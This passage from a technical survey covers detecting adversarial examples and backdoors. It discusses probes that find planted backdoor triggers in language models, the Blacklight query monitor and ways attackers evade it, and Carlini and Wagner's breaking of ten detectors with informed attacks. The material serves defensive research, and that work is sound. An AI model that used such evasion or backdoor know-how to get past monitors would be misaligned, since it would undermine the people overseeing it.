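If the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), their difference would be (2, 0), so the probe would use only the first value and score (2.8, 4) as 5.6 and (1.2, 0) as 2.4.

A probe could do well just by recognising the last word of the trigger, so in a second version of the test the team ended the clean questions with that word too. Probes on the raw input then did no better than guessing, but probes on later layers still worked. Their performance levelled off after about the fourth of the 32 layers, so the models must represent the backdoor's activation early.

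For each backdoor, the team took the ROC-AUC of the best layer, which had a mean of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. These figures are slightly optimistic because the team picked the best layer using the test data. The mean was 0.998 when the attacker had trained the model to give the planted response directly after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response could come anywhere after it. This gap is plausible, since a model has to represent the response when it is about to produce it, but may not do so earlier. The labels may also explain part of the gap, because a triggered question counted as negative if its response came after more than 50 tokens.

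None of this would help a defender who suspects a model but does not know its trigger. For every positive example, the team had to insert the true trigger and recognise the planted response. The experiment therefore shows that the activations contain the information, but not that a defender could find it. Probes are more practical when the defender can describe what they want to catch, as in the safeguards on some deployed language models.

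The TrojAI researchers also tried to find traces of a backdoor without training on labelled triggers. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, a lot of which correspond to recognisable ideas such as quantity or music. They compared a clean question-answering model with a backdoored one triggered by the word "playfully". If some feature belonged to the backdoor, inputs containing "playfully" should have activated a different set of features from other inputs, and the difference should have been larger in the backdoored model. This happened at several layers, but it also happened with the harmless word "talkative", so the team could not conclude that the autoencoders had found the backdoor.

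## Watching the stream of queries: Blacklight

Another kind of dynamic inspection compares inputs with one another, whereas invariant checking and alarm models judge each input on its own. It is meant to stop attackers who have no copy of the model and can only query it, as when a company offers a model over the internet. Such an attacker usually needs many attempts to find an adversarial example, and the attempts look alike.

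### Why the queries look alike

The attack on the digit classifier required knowing its weights. An attacker who doesn't know them, but can see the score of any image they send, can send the picture of a 7 and then send it again with one pixel slightly lighter. If the score rises, that pixel's weight is positive. Repeating this for each of the 1,000 pixels takes 1,001 queries in total and reveals the sign of every weight, so the attacker can then shift every pixel in the right direction. Any two of those 1,001 images differ in at most two pixels.

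Query-based attacks on neural networks work on the same principle, but change many pixels at once to use fewer queries. Score-based attacks use the probabilities that the model returns. Decision-based attacks use only the label. A tiny change to an ordinary image rarely affects the label, so these attacks search near the boundary between two classes, where a tiny change can flip it.

Li, Shan and colleagues (2022) found in *Blacklight* that, for ImageNet photographs, consecutive queries in an attack were 20 to 380 times closer to each other than randomly paired harmless images.

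Stateful detection means remembering earlier queries to spot such patterns. Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed a stateful detector in 2020 that examined each user account separately and banned accounts with too many similar queries. It needed about 52 queries to raise an alarm, and by then the attacker could switch to a new account. In one attack that Li and colleagues traced, the model answered 322 of 328 queries and the attack succeeded. Checking all accounts together would prevent this, but with a million stored images the method took 12 seconds per query, compared with 50 milliseconds for the classifier.

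### How Blacklight compares images

Blacklight pools queries from all accounts and stores a short fingerprint of each image. To make the fingerprint, it first quantises (coarsely rounds) the pixel values. With its usual step of 50, all values from 100 to 149 become 2, so most small changes disappear. It then lays the values out in a row and takes every run of 20 consecutive values (50 for some image types). A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and gives 3,053 overlapping segments.

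Next, Blacklight passes each segment through a cryptographic hash function, which produces a number that looks random but is always the same for the same segment. The fingerprint consists of the 50 largest numbers. If more than 25 of them also appear in any one stored fingerprint, Blacklight flags the query. The defender mixes secret random values into the rounding and the hashing so an outsider cannot compute the fingerprints.

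Here is an invented example with eight pixels, segments of three and fingerprints of four numbers. It leaves out the secret values.

| | First query | Second query |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 12, 130, 141, 210, 88, 60, 175, 48 | 15, 127, 144, 207, 91, 57, 178, 51 |
| Rounded | 0, 2, 2, 4, 1, 1, 3, 0 | 0, 2, 2, 4, 1, 1, 3, 1 |
| Hashes of the six segments | 417, 862, 95, 733, 590, 921 | 417, 862, 95, 733, 590, 208 |
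| Fingerprint | 921, 862, 733, 590 | 862, 733, 590, 417 |

All eight pixels changed, but only the last one crossed a rounding boundary, so only the last segment has a new hash. The fingerprints still share three hashes. If the threshold is two, Blacklight flags the second query. Without rounding, every segment would have changed and the fingerprints would have shared no hashes.

In the paper's first version, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) calculated how the threshold affects errors. Suppose two images have $N$ hashes each, of which $D$ differ. The first image's fingerprint is in effect a random draw of $S$ hashes from its $N$, and the overlap cannot exceed the number of shared hashes in that draw. With threshold $T$, therefore,

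$$P(\text{alarm}) \le \sum_{k=T+1}^{\min(S,\,N-D)} \frac{\binom{N-D}{k}\binom{D}{S-k}}{\binom{N}{S}}$$

For CIFAR-10 images and the usual settings, this limit is close to 1 if a tenth of the hashes differ, about 0.44 if half differ, and below 0.001 if 70% differ. Measured alarm rates followed the limit closely. But the formula covers a single pair of images, and Blacklight compares each query with everything in its memory. A harmless image therefore has more chances of a false match as the memory grows.

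### Detection rates and false alarms

Li and colleagues ran eight attacks on classifiers of digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 images and ImageNet photographs. They ran each attack 1,000 times per classifier, or 500 times on ImageNet. Blacklight detected every run before the attack succeeded. The table gives the averages for CIFAR-10.

| Attack | What it sees | Queries needed without Blacklight | Queries before detection | Share of queries flagged |
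|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, query-limited | Scores | 12,621 | 2 | 98.3% |
| ECO | Scores | 16,887 | 2 | 99.4% |
| NES, label-only | Labels | 67,126 | 2 | 98.7% |
| Boundary | Labels | 6,082 | 25 | 64.4% |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | 1,205 | 7 | 97.1% |
| QEBA | Labels | 1,009 | 6 | 96.9% |
| SurFree | Labels | 1,396 | 8 | 96.8% |
| Policy-driven | Labels | 1,198 | 7 | 97.3% |

Blacklight also detected attacks on the other classifiers after 2 to 8 queries, except for the Boundary attack, which took 18 to 42. That attack starts from an image of a different class and approaches the original slowly, so its early queries resemble each other less.

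The last column matters because every answered query gives the attacker some information. Blacklight refuses to answer the queries it flags but does not ban the account, so a false alarm denies a user only one answer. With these refusals, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. The Boundary attack still failed after a million, even though many of its queries were answered.

False positive rates were below 0.1% on the test images for all four classifiers. When the team sent a million ImageNet photographs without clearing the memory, the rate was 0.37%. They also collected 80,000 Flickr photographs for each of 20 keywords, such as "snail" and "teapot", and again found an average of 0.37%, ranging from 0.03% to 1.01%. On about 554,000 frames from YouTube videos, the rate was 1.74%.

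These rates are low for such similar images, but the team had first removed exact duplicates, which have identical fingerprints and would all have triggered detection. Flickr had an average of 1,036 duplicates per keyword, and counting them would have raised the rate to roughly 1.7%. A defender could reasonably let exact repeats through, since an attacker usually learns nothing from repeating a query. Even a rate of 0.37% would wrongly reject about 1.1 million images a day on a platform that receives 300 million, the figure the team quotes for Facebook.

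### Security cameras

A fixed camera can legitimately send a model thousands of nearly identical pictures. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, tested Blacklight on streams in which more than a quarter of the harmless images were camera stills. On average over five attacks, 31% of the queries Blacklight flagged on CIFAR-10 and 42% of those it flagged on ImageNet were harmless. They call this a false positive rate, but it is a share of flagged queries, so it isn't comparable with the 0.37% above. Tuning Blacklight's settings removed the false alarms, but the share of attack queries it caught fell from 97% to 67% on CIFAR-10 and from 91% to 54% on ImageNet.

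They propose a second check on any group of similar queries. It tracks the model's confidence in the class it gave the first image, and tests statistically whether each value depends on earlier ones. The values should be dependent in an attack, because the attacker chooses each query based on the previous answers. They argue that the values should vary independently in a series of camera stills. With this check, the share of flagged queries that were harmless fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet, and the detector still caught nearly all the attack queries.

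The check needs at least 15 similar queries, so detection is slower, taking 20 queries on average for CIFAR-10 and 45 for ImageNet. It also assumes that the model's confidence won't rise steadily over a harmless user's queries, which may not always be true. For example, confidence could rise steadily as a car drives slowly towards a camera.

### Should monitoring count?

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) tested Blacklight as part of a broader argument about how researchers judge defences. The tests used two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one trained normally and one trained on adversarial examples to make it harder to fool. Each faced two attacks, projected gradient descent, which used the model's exact gradient, and the Square attack, which used only its scores. Without a detector, both attacks succeeded in all 100 trials on each classifier. The team then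 added a detector with a memory of 50 queries, trying Blacklight, a detector that measured the largest pixel difference, and one that used a simpler hash. The defender won if the detector raised an alarm before the attack succeeded.

| Classifier and attack | Average queries needed without a detector | Defender wins, pixel difference | Defender wins, simpler hash | Defender wins, Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
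| Normal, projected gradient descent | 7 | 65 | 51 | 59 |
| Hardened, projected gradient descent | 21 | 94 | 87 | 93 |
| Normal, Square | 63 | 66 | 83 | 76 |
| Hardened, Square | 72 | 76 | 92 | 87 |

Blacklight did much worse here than in the original experiments, mainly because the attacks were much shorter. Any wrong label counted as a success here, whereas attackers in the original experiments had to produce a particular one. Projected gradient descent often fooled the normal classifier in its first round, before Blacklight had any earlier queries to compare. Hardening the classifier made the attacks longer and easier to detect. The simpler detectors did about as well as Blacklight, whose main advantage is that it can search a large store of past queries quickly, which these tests did not require.

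The results for projected gradient descent are also hard to apply in practice. An attacker who can compute the exact gradient normally has the model's parameters and could prepare the adversarial example on their own computer. The Square attack better represents an attacker who has to query the model.

Eykholt and colleagues found no false alarms on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, 117,577 photographs of landmarks and 4,890 voice commands. However, if the memory still held only 50 queries, few of the similar landmark photographs would have been in it at the same time.

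More broadly, the Blacklight team objects that researchers usually allow an attacker unlimited, unmonitored queries to a model. A defence then has to be built into the model and withstand every attack, and researchers dismiss any that falls short. The team compares this with login systems, which lock an account after several wrong passwords because nobody expects a password to survive unlimited guessing. They argue that real systems have logs, rate limits and staff who investigate alarms, so a monitor that only slows an attack down can still be useful.

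This is a good argument for including monitoring in a threat model, provided that the attacker has to query the defender's system. Some models used for security give outsiders no direct answers, which makes an attack even harder. But the usual worst-case test measures whether the model itself is robust, which still matters if the model leaks or the attacker needs only one query.

### What Blacklight has to know

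Blacklight stores no attack samples, but it is adversary-aware because it relies on assumptions about how attacks work. It can detect an attack only if the attacker refines an input over several queries, some of those queries closely resemble each other, and the earlier ones are still in its memory when the later ones arrive.

Li and colleagues tested the assumption of close resemblance by allowing larger changes to the image. When they tripled the limit on CIFAR-10, Blacklight detected 75% of Boundary attacks and 55% of HopSkipJump attacks, down from 100%. Lowering the threshold from 25 matching hashes to 15 raised these rates to 100% and 80%, but increased the false positive rate to 0.74%. Blacklight still detected the three other attacks every time.

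How long a query stays in a memory of fixed size depends on traffic. On a service that receives 300 million images a day, 50 queries arrive in about 14 milliseconds, so a 50-query memory shared by all users would be useless. Blacklight's fingerprints take up about 2 gigabytes per million images, so many services could store a day's worth or more.

In the original experiments, attackers who knew all of Blacklight's settings except the secret random values never succeeded by disguising their queries. Attackers who waited after each rejection until the defender cleared the memory did succeed, but with daily clearing even the fastest attack would have taken about three years on average. Later research, including work by Lee and colleagues, found that informed attackers can evade Blacklight and similar detectors.

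Blacklight cannot detect an adversarial example that an attacker prepared on another model and sent only once. Such examples often work on the target too, especially if the attacker has trained a substitute model to imitate the target. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest combining Blacklight with adversarial training. In a first test on CIFAR-10, they applied Blacklight to an ensemble of three adversarially trained networks, and the adversarial training stopped the substitute attack every time.

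Building a substitute usually takes queries too, so the defender has another chance to detect the attack. In *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) list query monitoring among the measures a provider can take against copying, but warn that protection can reduce service quality. The queries for a substitute can also be ordinary, varied inputs, which a search for near-duplicates may miss. In two of the four real-world cases that Eykholt and colleagues cite in support of monitoring, security researchers collected answers from a working product, an email filter in one case and a malware detector in the other, and used them to train a substitute that they could attack in private.

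## Detectors trained on known adversarial examples

Query monitoring does not help against an adversarial example that arrives only once, so the defender has to judge that single input. The most direct approach is to run known attacks against one's own model, collect the adversarial examples they produce, and train a detector to recognise similar ones. Two research teams published detectors of this kind in February 2017, and one team also tried a test that does not require collecting adversarial examples.

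### Testing a batch of inputs

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, began by arguing that detection must be possible. A classifier does well on inputs from the same distribution as its training data. It does badly on adversarial examples, so these must come from a different distribution, and a statistical test will find the difference if it has enough examples. The argument doesn't establish how many are enough, and Grosse and colleagues concede that the number could be infinite.

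Their test measures the maximum mean discrepancy between clean inputs $x_i$ and suspicious inputs $y_j$:

$$\text{MMD} = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \left( \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} f(y_j) \right)$$

This is the largest gap between the two averages that any function $f$ in a chosen family can produce. With the family they used, its square equals the average similarity within the clean group, plus the average similarity within the suspicious group, minus twice the average similarity between the groups. Suppose each input is a single number, the clean inputs are 0 and 1, the suspicious inputs are 3 and 4, and two inputs at distance $d$ have similarity $e^{-d^2/2}$. The average similarity is 0.80 within each group and 0.04 between them, so the squared discrepancy is about 1.53. If the suspicious inputs were also 0 and 1, the discrepancy would be 0.

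To find out how large a discrepancy chance alone would produce, the team redrew groups at random from the available data 10,000 times. The test flags a batch if fewer than 5% of the draws show a discrepancy at least as large as the observed one, so it also flags about 5% of clean batches.

An attack counted as detected at a given batch size only if the test raised an alarm in all 200 repetitions. On handwritten digits, detection required 10 inputs for an attack on a support vector machine, 50 for the fast gradient sign method, and 100 for the saliency map attack, which makes large changes to a few pixels. Batches of 10 to 50 were enough for Android malware and medical data. But an attack on decision trees, which changed one pixel per digit on average, went undetected even in batches of 500.

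The measured discrepancies explain the failure. The discrepancy from the training data was 0.105 for clean test digits, 0.100 for the one-pixel attack and 0.603 for the fast gradient sign method at its stronger setting. Harmless blurring scored 1.02, higher than any of the attacks, so images from a smudged camera lens would score as more suspicious than adversarial ones.

The defender needs only clean data before running the test, but most of the batch being tested must be adversarial. Detection became less reliable as Grosse and colleagues mixed in clean inputs. An alarm also doesn't show which inputs are adversarial, and they describe the test as a way to study adversarial examples rather than a defence.

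### An extra class for attacks

To detect individual adversarial inputs, researchers trained a digit classifier, attacked it, and then trained a new classifier on both clean and adversarial digits, labelling all the adversarial ones as an eleventh class. They then attacked the new classifier and counted how many of the new adversarial examples it assigned to that class.

A classifier trained on examples from the fast gradient sign method caught at least 99.7% of new examples from that attack when it changed each pixel by 0.2 or more. A classifier trained on examples from the saliency map attack caught 83.8% of new ones and misclassified nearly all the rest. Accuracy on clean digits fell only slightly, from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%, and about 0.5% of clean digits ended up in the extra class.

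The figure for the fast gradient sign method may overstate how well the detector works. That attack only pushes an image away from its correct label, so the image can end up in the extra class. In the saliency map attack, the team always aimed for a genuine class, as a real attacker would, and about one attempt in six succeeded.

In their abstract, Grosse and colleagues report that the extra class either detects over 80% of adversarial examples or forces the attacker to make changes more than 150% larger. The second result comes from the malware data, where training with the extra class did not make the classifier more robust. The attacker had to alter 5.8 features of each app on average instead of 2.3. Since the team described each app by 955 features, the attacker still had to change well under 1% of them. (In practice the app must also keep working, a restriction that the team deliberately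 left out in order to face a stronger attacker.)

The extra class did better against examples prepared on a substitute model. On the malware data, when the substitute had no extra class of its own, 98.6% of these examples were assigned to the extra class and only 0.8% fooled the classifier. The share that fooled it rose to 35.8% when the substitute also had an extra class. This suggests that the method can be useful against an attacker who doesn't know about it.

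On the digits, the team also trained the extra class on one attack and tested it on the other. Training on the saliency map attack worked well against the fast gradient sign method, with 77% to nearly 100% of examples detected, depending on the size of the change. When trained on the fast gradient sign method, the classifier caught 9.6% of the saliency map examples and was fooled by the other 90.4%. A defender who had tried only the fast gradient sign method would have measured almost perfect detection and missed this weakness. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the defender does not necessarily need to know the attack, but in these tests that held only when the classifier was trained on the saliency map attack. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey of the field, is more critical, arguing that a method that needs data about an attack before training stays vulnerable to new attacks. It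 also points out that the tests used small models with few classes.

### A detector branching off the classifier

In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) froze the classifier's weights and attached a small second network to one of its middle layers. This second network estimates the probability that an input is adversarial. Because it takes the classifier's activations as input, it also counts as dynamic inspection. Dense-Layer-Analysis later worked on the same principle.

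A team at Bosch trained a detector on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, generating one adversarial version of each training image. The test set was balanced in the same way, so guessing would be 50% accurate. On CIFAR-10, they report that the detector was more than 80% accurate for every attack that reduced the classifier's accuracy below 30%, even though people could not see the changes to the images.

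They then tested each detector on attacks other than the one it was trained on. The table shows the results for photographs of ten kinds of object from ImageNet. Two of the attacks have a "maximum" version, which measures a perturbation by the largest change to any one pixel value, and a "total" version, which measures its Euclidean length, combining all the changes.

| Detector trained on | Tested on fast gradient sign | Tested on iterative, maximum | Tested on iterative, total | Tested on DeepFool, total | Tested on DeepFool, maximum |
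|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Iterative, maximum | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Iterative, total | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| DeepFool, total | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| DeepFool, maximum | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, shows how each detector scored on the attack it was trained on. A low score off the diagonal means that the detector learned features of its own attack that the other attack lacks. For example, the detector trained on the fast gradient sign method scored only 0.61 on the "total" version of DeepFool. Those images can be detected, since a detector trained on them scored 0.85.

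The drop from 0.89 to 0.61 also understates the fall in detection, because half of the test images are clean and the detector treats those the same in both tests. If it correctly passes a share $c$ of clean images and catches a share $r$ of attacks, its accuracy is $(c + r)/2$. An accuracy of 0.89 on the familiar attack means that $c$ and $r$ are both at least 0.78, since neither can exceed 1. With the same $c$, an accuracy of 0.61 means that $r$ is between 0.22 and 0.44. The detector therefore caught at least 78% of the familiar attacks but at most 44% of the unfamiliar ones.

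Metzen and colleagues conclude that detection transfers best between similar attacks and from stronger attacks to weaker ones. This suggests training on the strongest attack available, and the two DeepFool rows support doing so. But on CIFAR-10, detectors trained on DeepFool did poorly on other attacks, while those trained on the iterative attacks did relatively well on DeepFool. A defender with a new dataset therefore can't tell in advance which attack is best to train on.

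The size of the perturbation matters even when the attack stays the same. Detectors trained on small changes usually worked on larger ones, but those trained on large changes often missed small ones. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes the same weakness in a similar detector from another team. Metzen and colleagues found an exception with the "total" version of the iterative attack at its smallest setting. A detector trained on exactly those images did no better than guessing, while one trained on changes three times as large scored 0.78 on them. They suspect that the first detector's training got stuck, so a poor score can also reflect a badly trained detector.

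### Comparing an input with an altered copy

Other methods of that time relied on adversarial perturbations often being fragile, rather than teaching a detector what attacks look like. If the defender coarsens or blurs the image slightly, the classifier usually still labels an ordinary picture of a dog as a dog, whereas an adversarial picture often reverts to its original class. The defender therefore runs the model on both the input and an altered copy and compares the outputs.

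In *Feature Squeezing* (2017), Xu, Evans and Qi used three ways of altering the copy. The first reduces the number of possible pixel values. With one bit per pixel, every value below 0.5 becomes 0 and every value above it becomes 1, so a dark pixel still becomes 0 if an attacker has raised it from 0.1 to 0.4. The second replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which removes isolated specks. The third averages similar patches from different parts of the image.

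If $g_k$ is the probability that the model gives to class $k$, the score for an input $x$ and its altered copy $x'$ is

$$\text{score} = \sum_k \left| g_k(x) - g_k(x') \right|$$

The score runs from 0 to 2. If the probabilities for three classes change from 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 to 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, the score is 0.80 + 0.77 + 0.03 = 1.60. The detector computes the score for several alterations and keeps the highest, because each alteration works best on certain attacks.

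The defender needs only clean images to set the threshold. Xu and colleagues chose a threshold that no more than 5% of clean images exceeded, which fixes the false positive rate at about 5%. The threshold was 0.003 for digits but 1.14 for CIFAR-10, because coarsening hardly affects the model's output for a black-and-white digit but can change it a lot for a small colour picture.

The table gives the share of successful attacks that the best combination of alterations caught. Where the team ran an attack with two target classes, the table shows both results. The three Carlini and Wagner attacks limit the largest change, the total change and the number of changed pixels, respectively.

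| Attack | Digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 100% | 21% | 43% |
| Basic iterative | 98% | 55% | 64% |
| DeepFool | – | 77% | 79% |
| Carlini and Wagner, largest change | 100%, 100% | 98%, 100% | 98%, 100% |
| Carlini and Wagner, total change | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 92%, 100% |
| Carlini and Wagner, few pixels | 91%, 94% | 98%, 100% | 98%, 100% |
| Saliency map | 100%, 100% | 84%, 89% | – |

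On colour images, the detector caught the strongest attacks of the day most easily and had the most trouble with the crudest, the fast gradient sign method. A plausible reason is that Carlini and Wagner's attacks look for the smallest change that works, so slightly altering the image again can undo the attack. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the maximum allowed, which may push the image well past the boundary between two classes. The size of the change cannot fully explain the results, because the basic iterative method made smaller changes on CIFAR-10 than some of the attacks that the detector caught almost every time.

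The overall detection rate for CIFAR-10, 84.5%, depends on the mix of attacks. Six of the eleven attacks were versions of Carlini and Wagner's, and the average detection rate for the other five is 65%.

*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* explains that reviews commonly call detectors supervised if they learn from adversarial examples and unsupervised if they use only clean data. Feature squeezing is unsupervised by this definition because it needs no attack examples for training or for setting its threshold. But known attacks still influenced the choice of alterations, because Xu and colleagues tried many at different strengths, and the results above are for the combination that did best against their collection of attacks.

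### Matching the alteration to the image

The same is true of a closely related method, whose developers claim to need no prior knowledge of attacks. Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction*, noticed that the best alteration depends on the image. Reducing digits to two grey levels worked well, but photographs needed six. They let the detector choose by measuring the image's entropy:

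$$H = -\sum_{i=0}^{255} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of pixels with value $i$. An image that is half black and half white has an entropy of 1, and one that uses all 256 values equally has an entropy of 8. The detector reduces an image to two levels if its entropy is below 4 and to four levels if it is between 4 and 5. Above 5, it uses six levels and also smooths the image. It flags the input if the altered copy gets a different label, so it uses no detection score or threshold.

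Liang and colleagues chose the entropy limits, the numbers of levels and the smoothing filter by trying the options on adversarial examples from the fast gradient sign method. The defender therefore needs attack examples to choose these settings, though not to train a model, and can reuse the settings on other classifiers.

Their experiments test transfer fairly well, because they used DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attacks only after fixing the settings. F1 scores were 0.94 and 0.96 on DeepFool and between 0.96 and nearly 1 on Carlini and Wagner's attacks. Scores were lower on photographs altered with the fast gradient sign method, the attack used for tuning, at 0.90 for the smaller changes and 0.84 for changes twice as large. This method was also the harder case for feature squeezing.

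Liang and colleagues report an overall false positive rate of 2.1%, but most of the clean images used to calculate it were digits, and many of those were counted several times. The detector wrongly flagged between 5% and 9% of the photographs in the DeepFool and fast gradient sign tests. They also excluded attacks that make large changes to a few pixels, because a filter strong enough to remove those changes would damage the rest of the image. Feature squeezing used a median filter to catch nearly all of Carlini and Wagner's attacks of this kind on colour images, so this limit comes from the choice of filter, not from filtering in general.

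Liang and colleagues criticise feature squeezing for needing adversarial examples to set its threshold. They may be referring to an earlier version, because the published one sets the threshold using only clean images.

### Attacking the input again

*Attack as Detection* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring fragility by running a known attack on every input the model receives and recording how much effort it takes to change the label. Training pushes normal examples well away from the boundaries between classes, while many attacks stop as soon as they cross one. An adversarial example should therefore be easier to attack than a normal input.

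For example, in the digit classifier with weights of ±0.1, the attacker shifted 1,000 pixels by 0.03 each and raised the score of a 7 from −2 to +1. If the defender attacks this image in steps of 0.002 per pixel, each step lowers the score by 0.2, and the label flips back after six steps. A genuine 3 that scores +2 takes eleven steps to flip, so a limit of eight steps would separate the two images.

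An attacker can get around this limit by shifting the input further than necessary. With a shift of 0.05, the 7 scores +3 and takes sixteen steps to flip, more than the genuine 3 takes. Zhao and colleagues address this by combining their method with a second detector for large perturbations, or with adversarial training.

They also apply the idea to backdoors, where they expect the opposite result. An attacker trains a trigger to work on many different inputs, so an image that carries it should be unusually hard to push out of the target class. A successful attack on such an image may take very many steps, so the detector stops after a fixed number and examines the hidden-layer values instead.

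The defender does not have to retrain or modify the protected model, and could set a limit on the number of steps using only clean inputs. But the method has to run a working attack on each input, and its measurements depend on the attack used. Its main assumption is that adversarial examples end up close to a decision boundary, not that the attacker found them in a particular way.

### Attacks outside the collection

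Trained detectors and those that alter the input tend to miss different attacks. Metzen and colleagues' detectors often missed perturbations smaller than those they were trained on. Feature squeezing and noise reduction had most trouble with the fast gradient sign method, which is among the easiest attacks for a trained detector to learn to recognise. A defender could use both kinds together, but would probably get more false alarms, as happened when Ma and colleagues combined two kinds of invariant.

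Collecting more kinds of attack also helps, but only up to a point. Grosse and colleagues note that a defender could, in theory, fill the extra class with samples from everywhere except the regions where genuine inputs lie, and then assume nothing about the attacker. They call this infeasible. Even with only black and white pixels, there are about $10^{236}$ possible images of the size they used for digits.

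NeuroTrace, the graph-based detector from April 2026, did much better on unseen attacks than Metzen and colleagues' detectors, whose accuracy on such attacks ranged from 61% to 89%. But the attacks used to test it could change each pixel more than ten times as much as the DeepFool attacks in the 2017 experiment, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to a better detector rather than more conspicuous attacks.

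Transfer is also an easier test for a detector than a deliberate attempt to evade it. Carlini and Wagner showed in 2017 that deliberate attacks could evade the detectors of Grosse, Metzen and their colleagues.

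## The 2017 re-test of ten detectors and the evaluations that followed

By May 2017 several groups had published detectors for adversarial examples, mostly tested against weak attacks whose designers knew nothing of the detector. Carlini and Wagner ran the same tests on all ten detectors from the first seven papers, using a stronger attack and also letting the attacker know about the detector.

### The ten detectors

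Three of the ten detectors train a neural network to recognise attacks. Grosse and colleagues add an extra class for attacks to the classifier, Gong and colleagues train a separate network on the images, and Metzen and colleagues train one on the classifier's hidden layers.

Three more detectors use principal component analysis, which rewrites data as a sum of patterns, ordered by how much they vary across the training set. Hendrycks and Gimpel looked for unusual patterns in the image, and Xin Li and Fuxin Li did the same in the classifier's hidden layers. Bhagoji and colleagues had the classifier use only the patterns that vary most.

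Two detectors are statistical tests. Grosse and colleagues' test examines batches of images, and Feinman and colleagues' density test measures how close an input's last hidden-layer values lie to those of training images with the same label. The remaining two run the model under altered conditions. Feinman and colleagues switched off random neurons (dropout) and measured how much the output varied from run to run. Li and Li blurred the image.

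Carlini and Wagner tested the detectors on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 with their own attack, which alters an image so that the classifier gives it a chosen wrong label. The attack nearly always succeeds when the size of the change is unlimited, so they measured how much larger a change each detector forced. On an undefended digit classifier, the average change had a Euclidean length of 2.05, equivalent to changing every pixel by about 7% of its range.

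In the table, "false alarms" means the share of clean images that the detector flagged.

| Detector | Uninformed attacker, digits | Uninformed attacker, CIFAR-10 | Informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | 98.5% caught | 70% caught, 40% false alarms | Always succeeded; change 10% larger on digits |
| Separate network on the image | 98% caught | 70% caught, 40% false alarms | Always succeeded; change 13% larger on digits |
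| Network on hidden layers | – | 81% caught, 28% false alarms | Succeeded; change 34% larger on CIFAR-10 |
| Unusual patterns in the image | Worked | No detectable difference | Succeeded |
| Leading patterns only | – | – | Succeeded with a smaller change than an ordinary convolutional network requires |
| Unusual patterns in hidden layers | 62% caught, 37% false alarms | 56% caught, 40% false alarms | – |
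| Test on batches | Missed 100 images | Missed 10,000 images | – |
| Density test | Worked | Failed | Succeeded; change 86% larger on digits |
| Dropout | 75% caught | 95% caught | 98% succeeded; change 80% larger on digits, about five times as large on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurring | 80% of attacks undone | – | Succeeded; change no larger |

Some cells in the last column are empty because a detector that misses attacks by someone unaware of it will also miss attacks by someone who knows about it. The figures for hidden-layer patterns cover only the first of several checks. The complete detector required an image to pass every check, and would have rejected 92% of clean digits and 98% of clean CIFAR-10 images.

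Metzen and colleagues' detector shows how much better a defence can look when it is tested only against weak attacks. Carlini and Wagner confirmed that it caught 99% of attacks made with the fast gradient sign method or the saliency map attack. Even when they trained it on their own attack, it caught a smaller share of those attacks and wrongly flagged more than a quarter of clean images. They also found it very hard to train, so a better-trained version might have done somewhat better. They generally had to rebuild detectors from their descriptions, because the developers of seven of the ten had not released their code. This leaves some doubt about individual figures but little about the overall result.

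Carlini and Wagner call dropout the only detector they did not completely break. Their first informed attack failed, with the detector still catching 60% of adversarial examples. If they had stopped there, they would have reported a fairly robust defence. A revised attack succeeded 98% of the time, but its changes to the digits were almost large enough for people to notice. On CIFAR-10 the changes remained invisible. Carlini and Wagner also say that defeating dropout required the largest change of any detector, although their own figure for the density test on digits is slightly higher (3.81 against 3.68).

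### An attacker without the detector's parameters

To test an attacker with limited knowledge, Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half. The defender trained on one half, and the attacker trained a copy of the defended model on the other. The attacker then generated adversarial examples against the copy and tried them on the original.

These attacks succeeded 98% of the time with or without the extra class, and the average change was 5.3 with it and 5.1 without it. Keeping the parameters secret more than doubled the change an attacker needed, but it did so for the undefended classifier too, and the detector added only 4%. Against the density test, an attacker who had 5% of the training data did as well as one who knew everything. With dropout, 90% of the attacks on digits carried over to the defender's model, and 98% did once the attacker made the change 15% larger.

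These attackers still had similar data and, where the detector was a separate model, access to the classifier itself, so the results provide little evidence about attacks by an outsider who has neither.

### Why success on digits did not carry over

Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector worked on digits because adversarial examples had large values on the last principal components, where genuine digits have values close to zero. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the pixels at the edge of the image. Each digit in the dataset sits in the middle of a larger square, so the border pixels are almost always exactly 0. Ordinary attacks change every pixel a little, and the detector was picking up the changes at the border.

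An attacker can avoid detection by leaving the image's blank border unchanged. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and the detector found no difference between clean and adversarial versions of them. The difference it had relied on came from the earlier dataset rather than from adversarial examples in general.

The density test failed on CIFAR-10 because, for 80% of the images, it rated the adversarial version as more typical of its new class than the original was of its own. Carlini and Wagner suggest that the test worked on digits because it amounts to comparing an input with its nearest neighbours, which was already known to help with digits.

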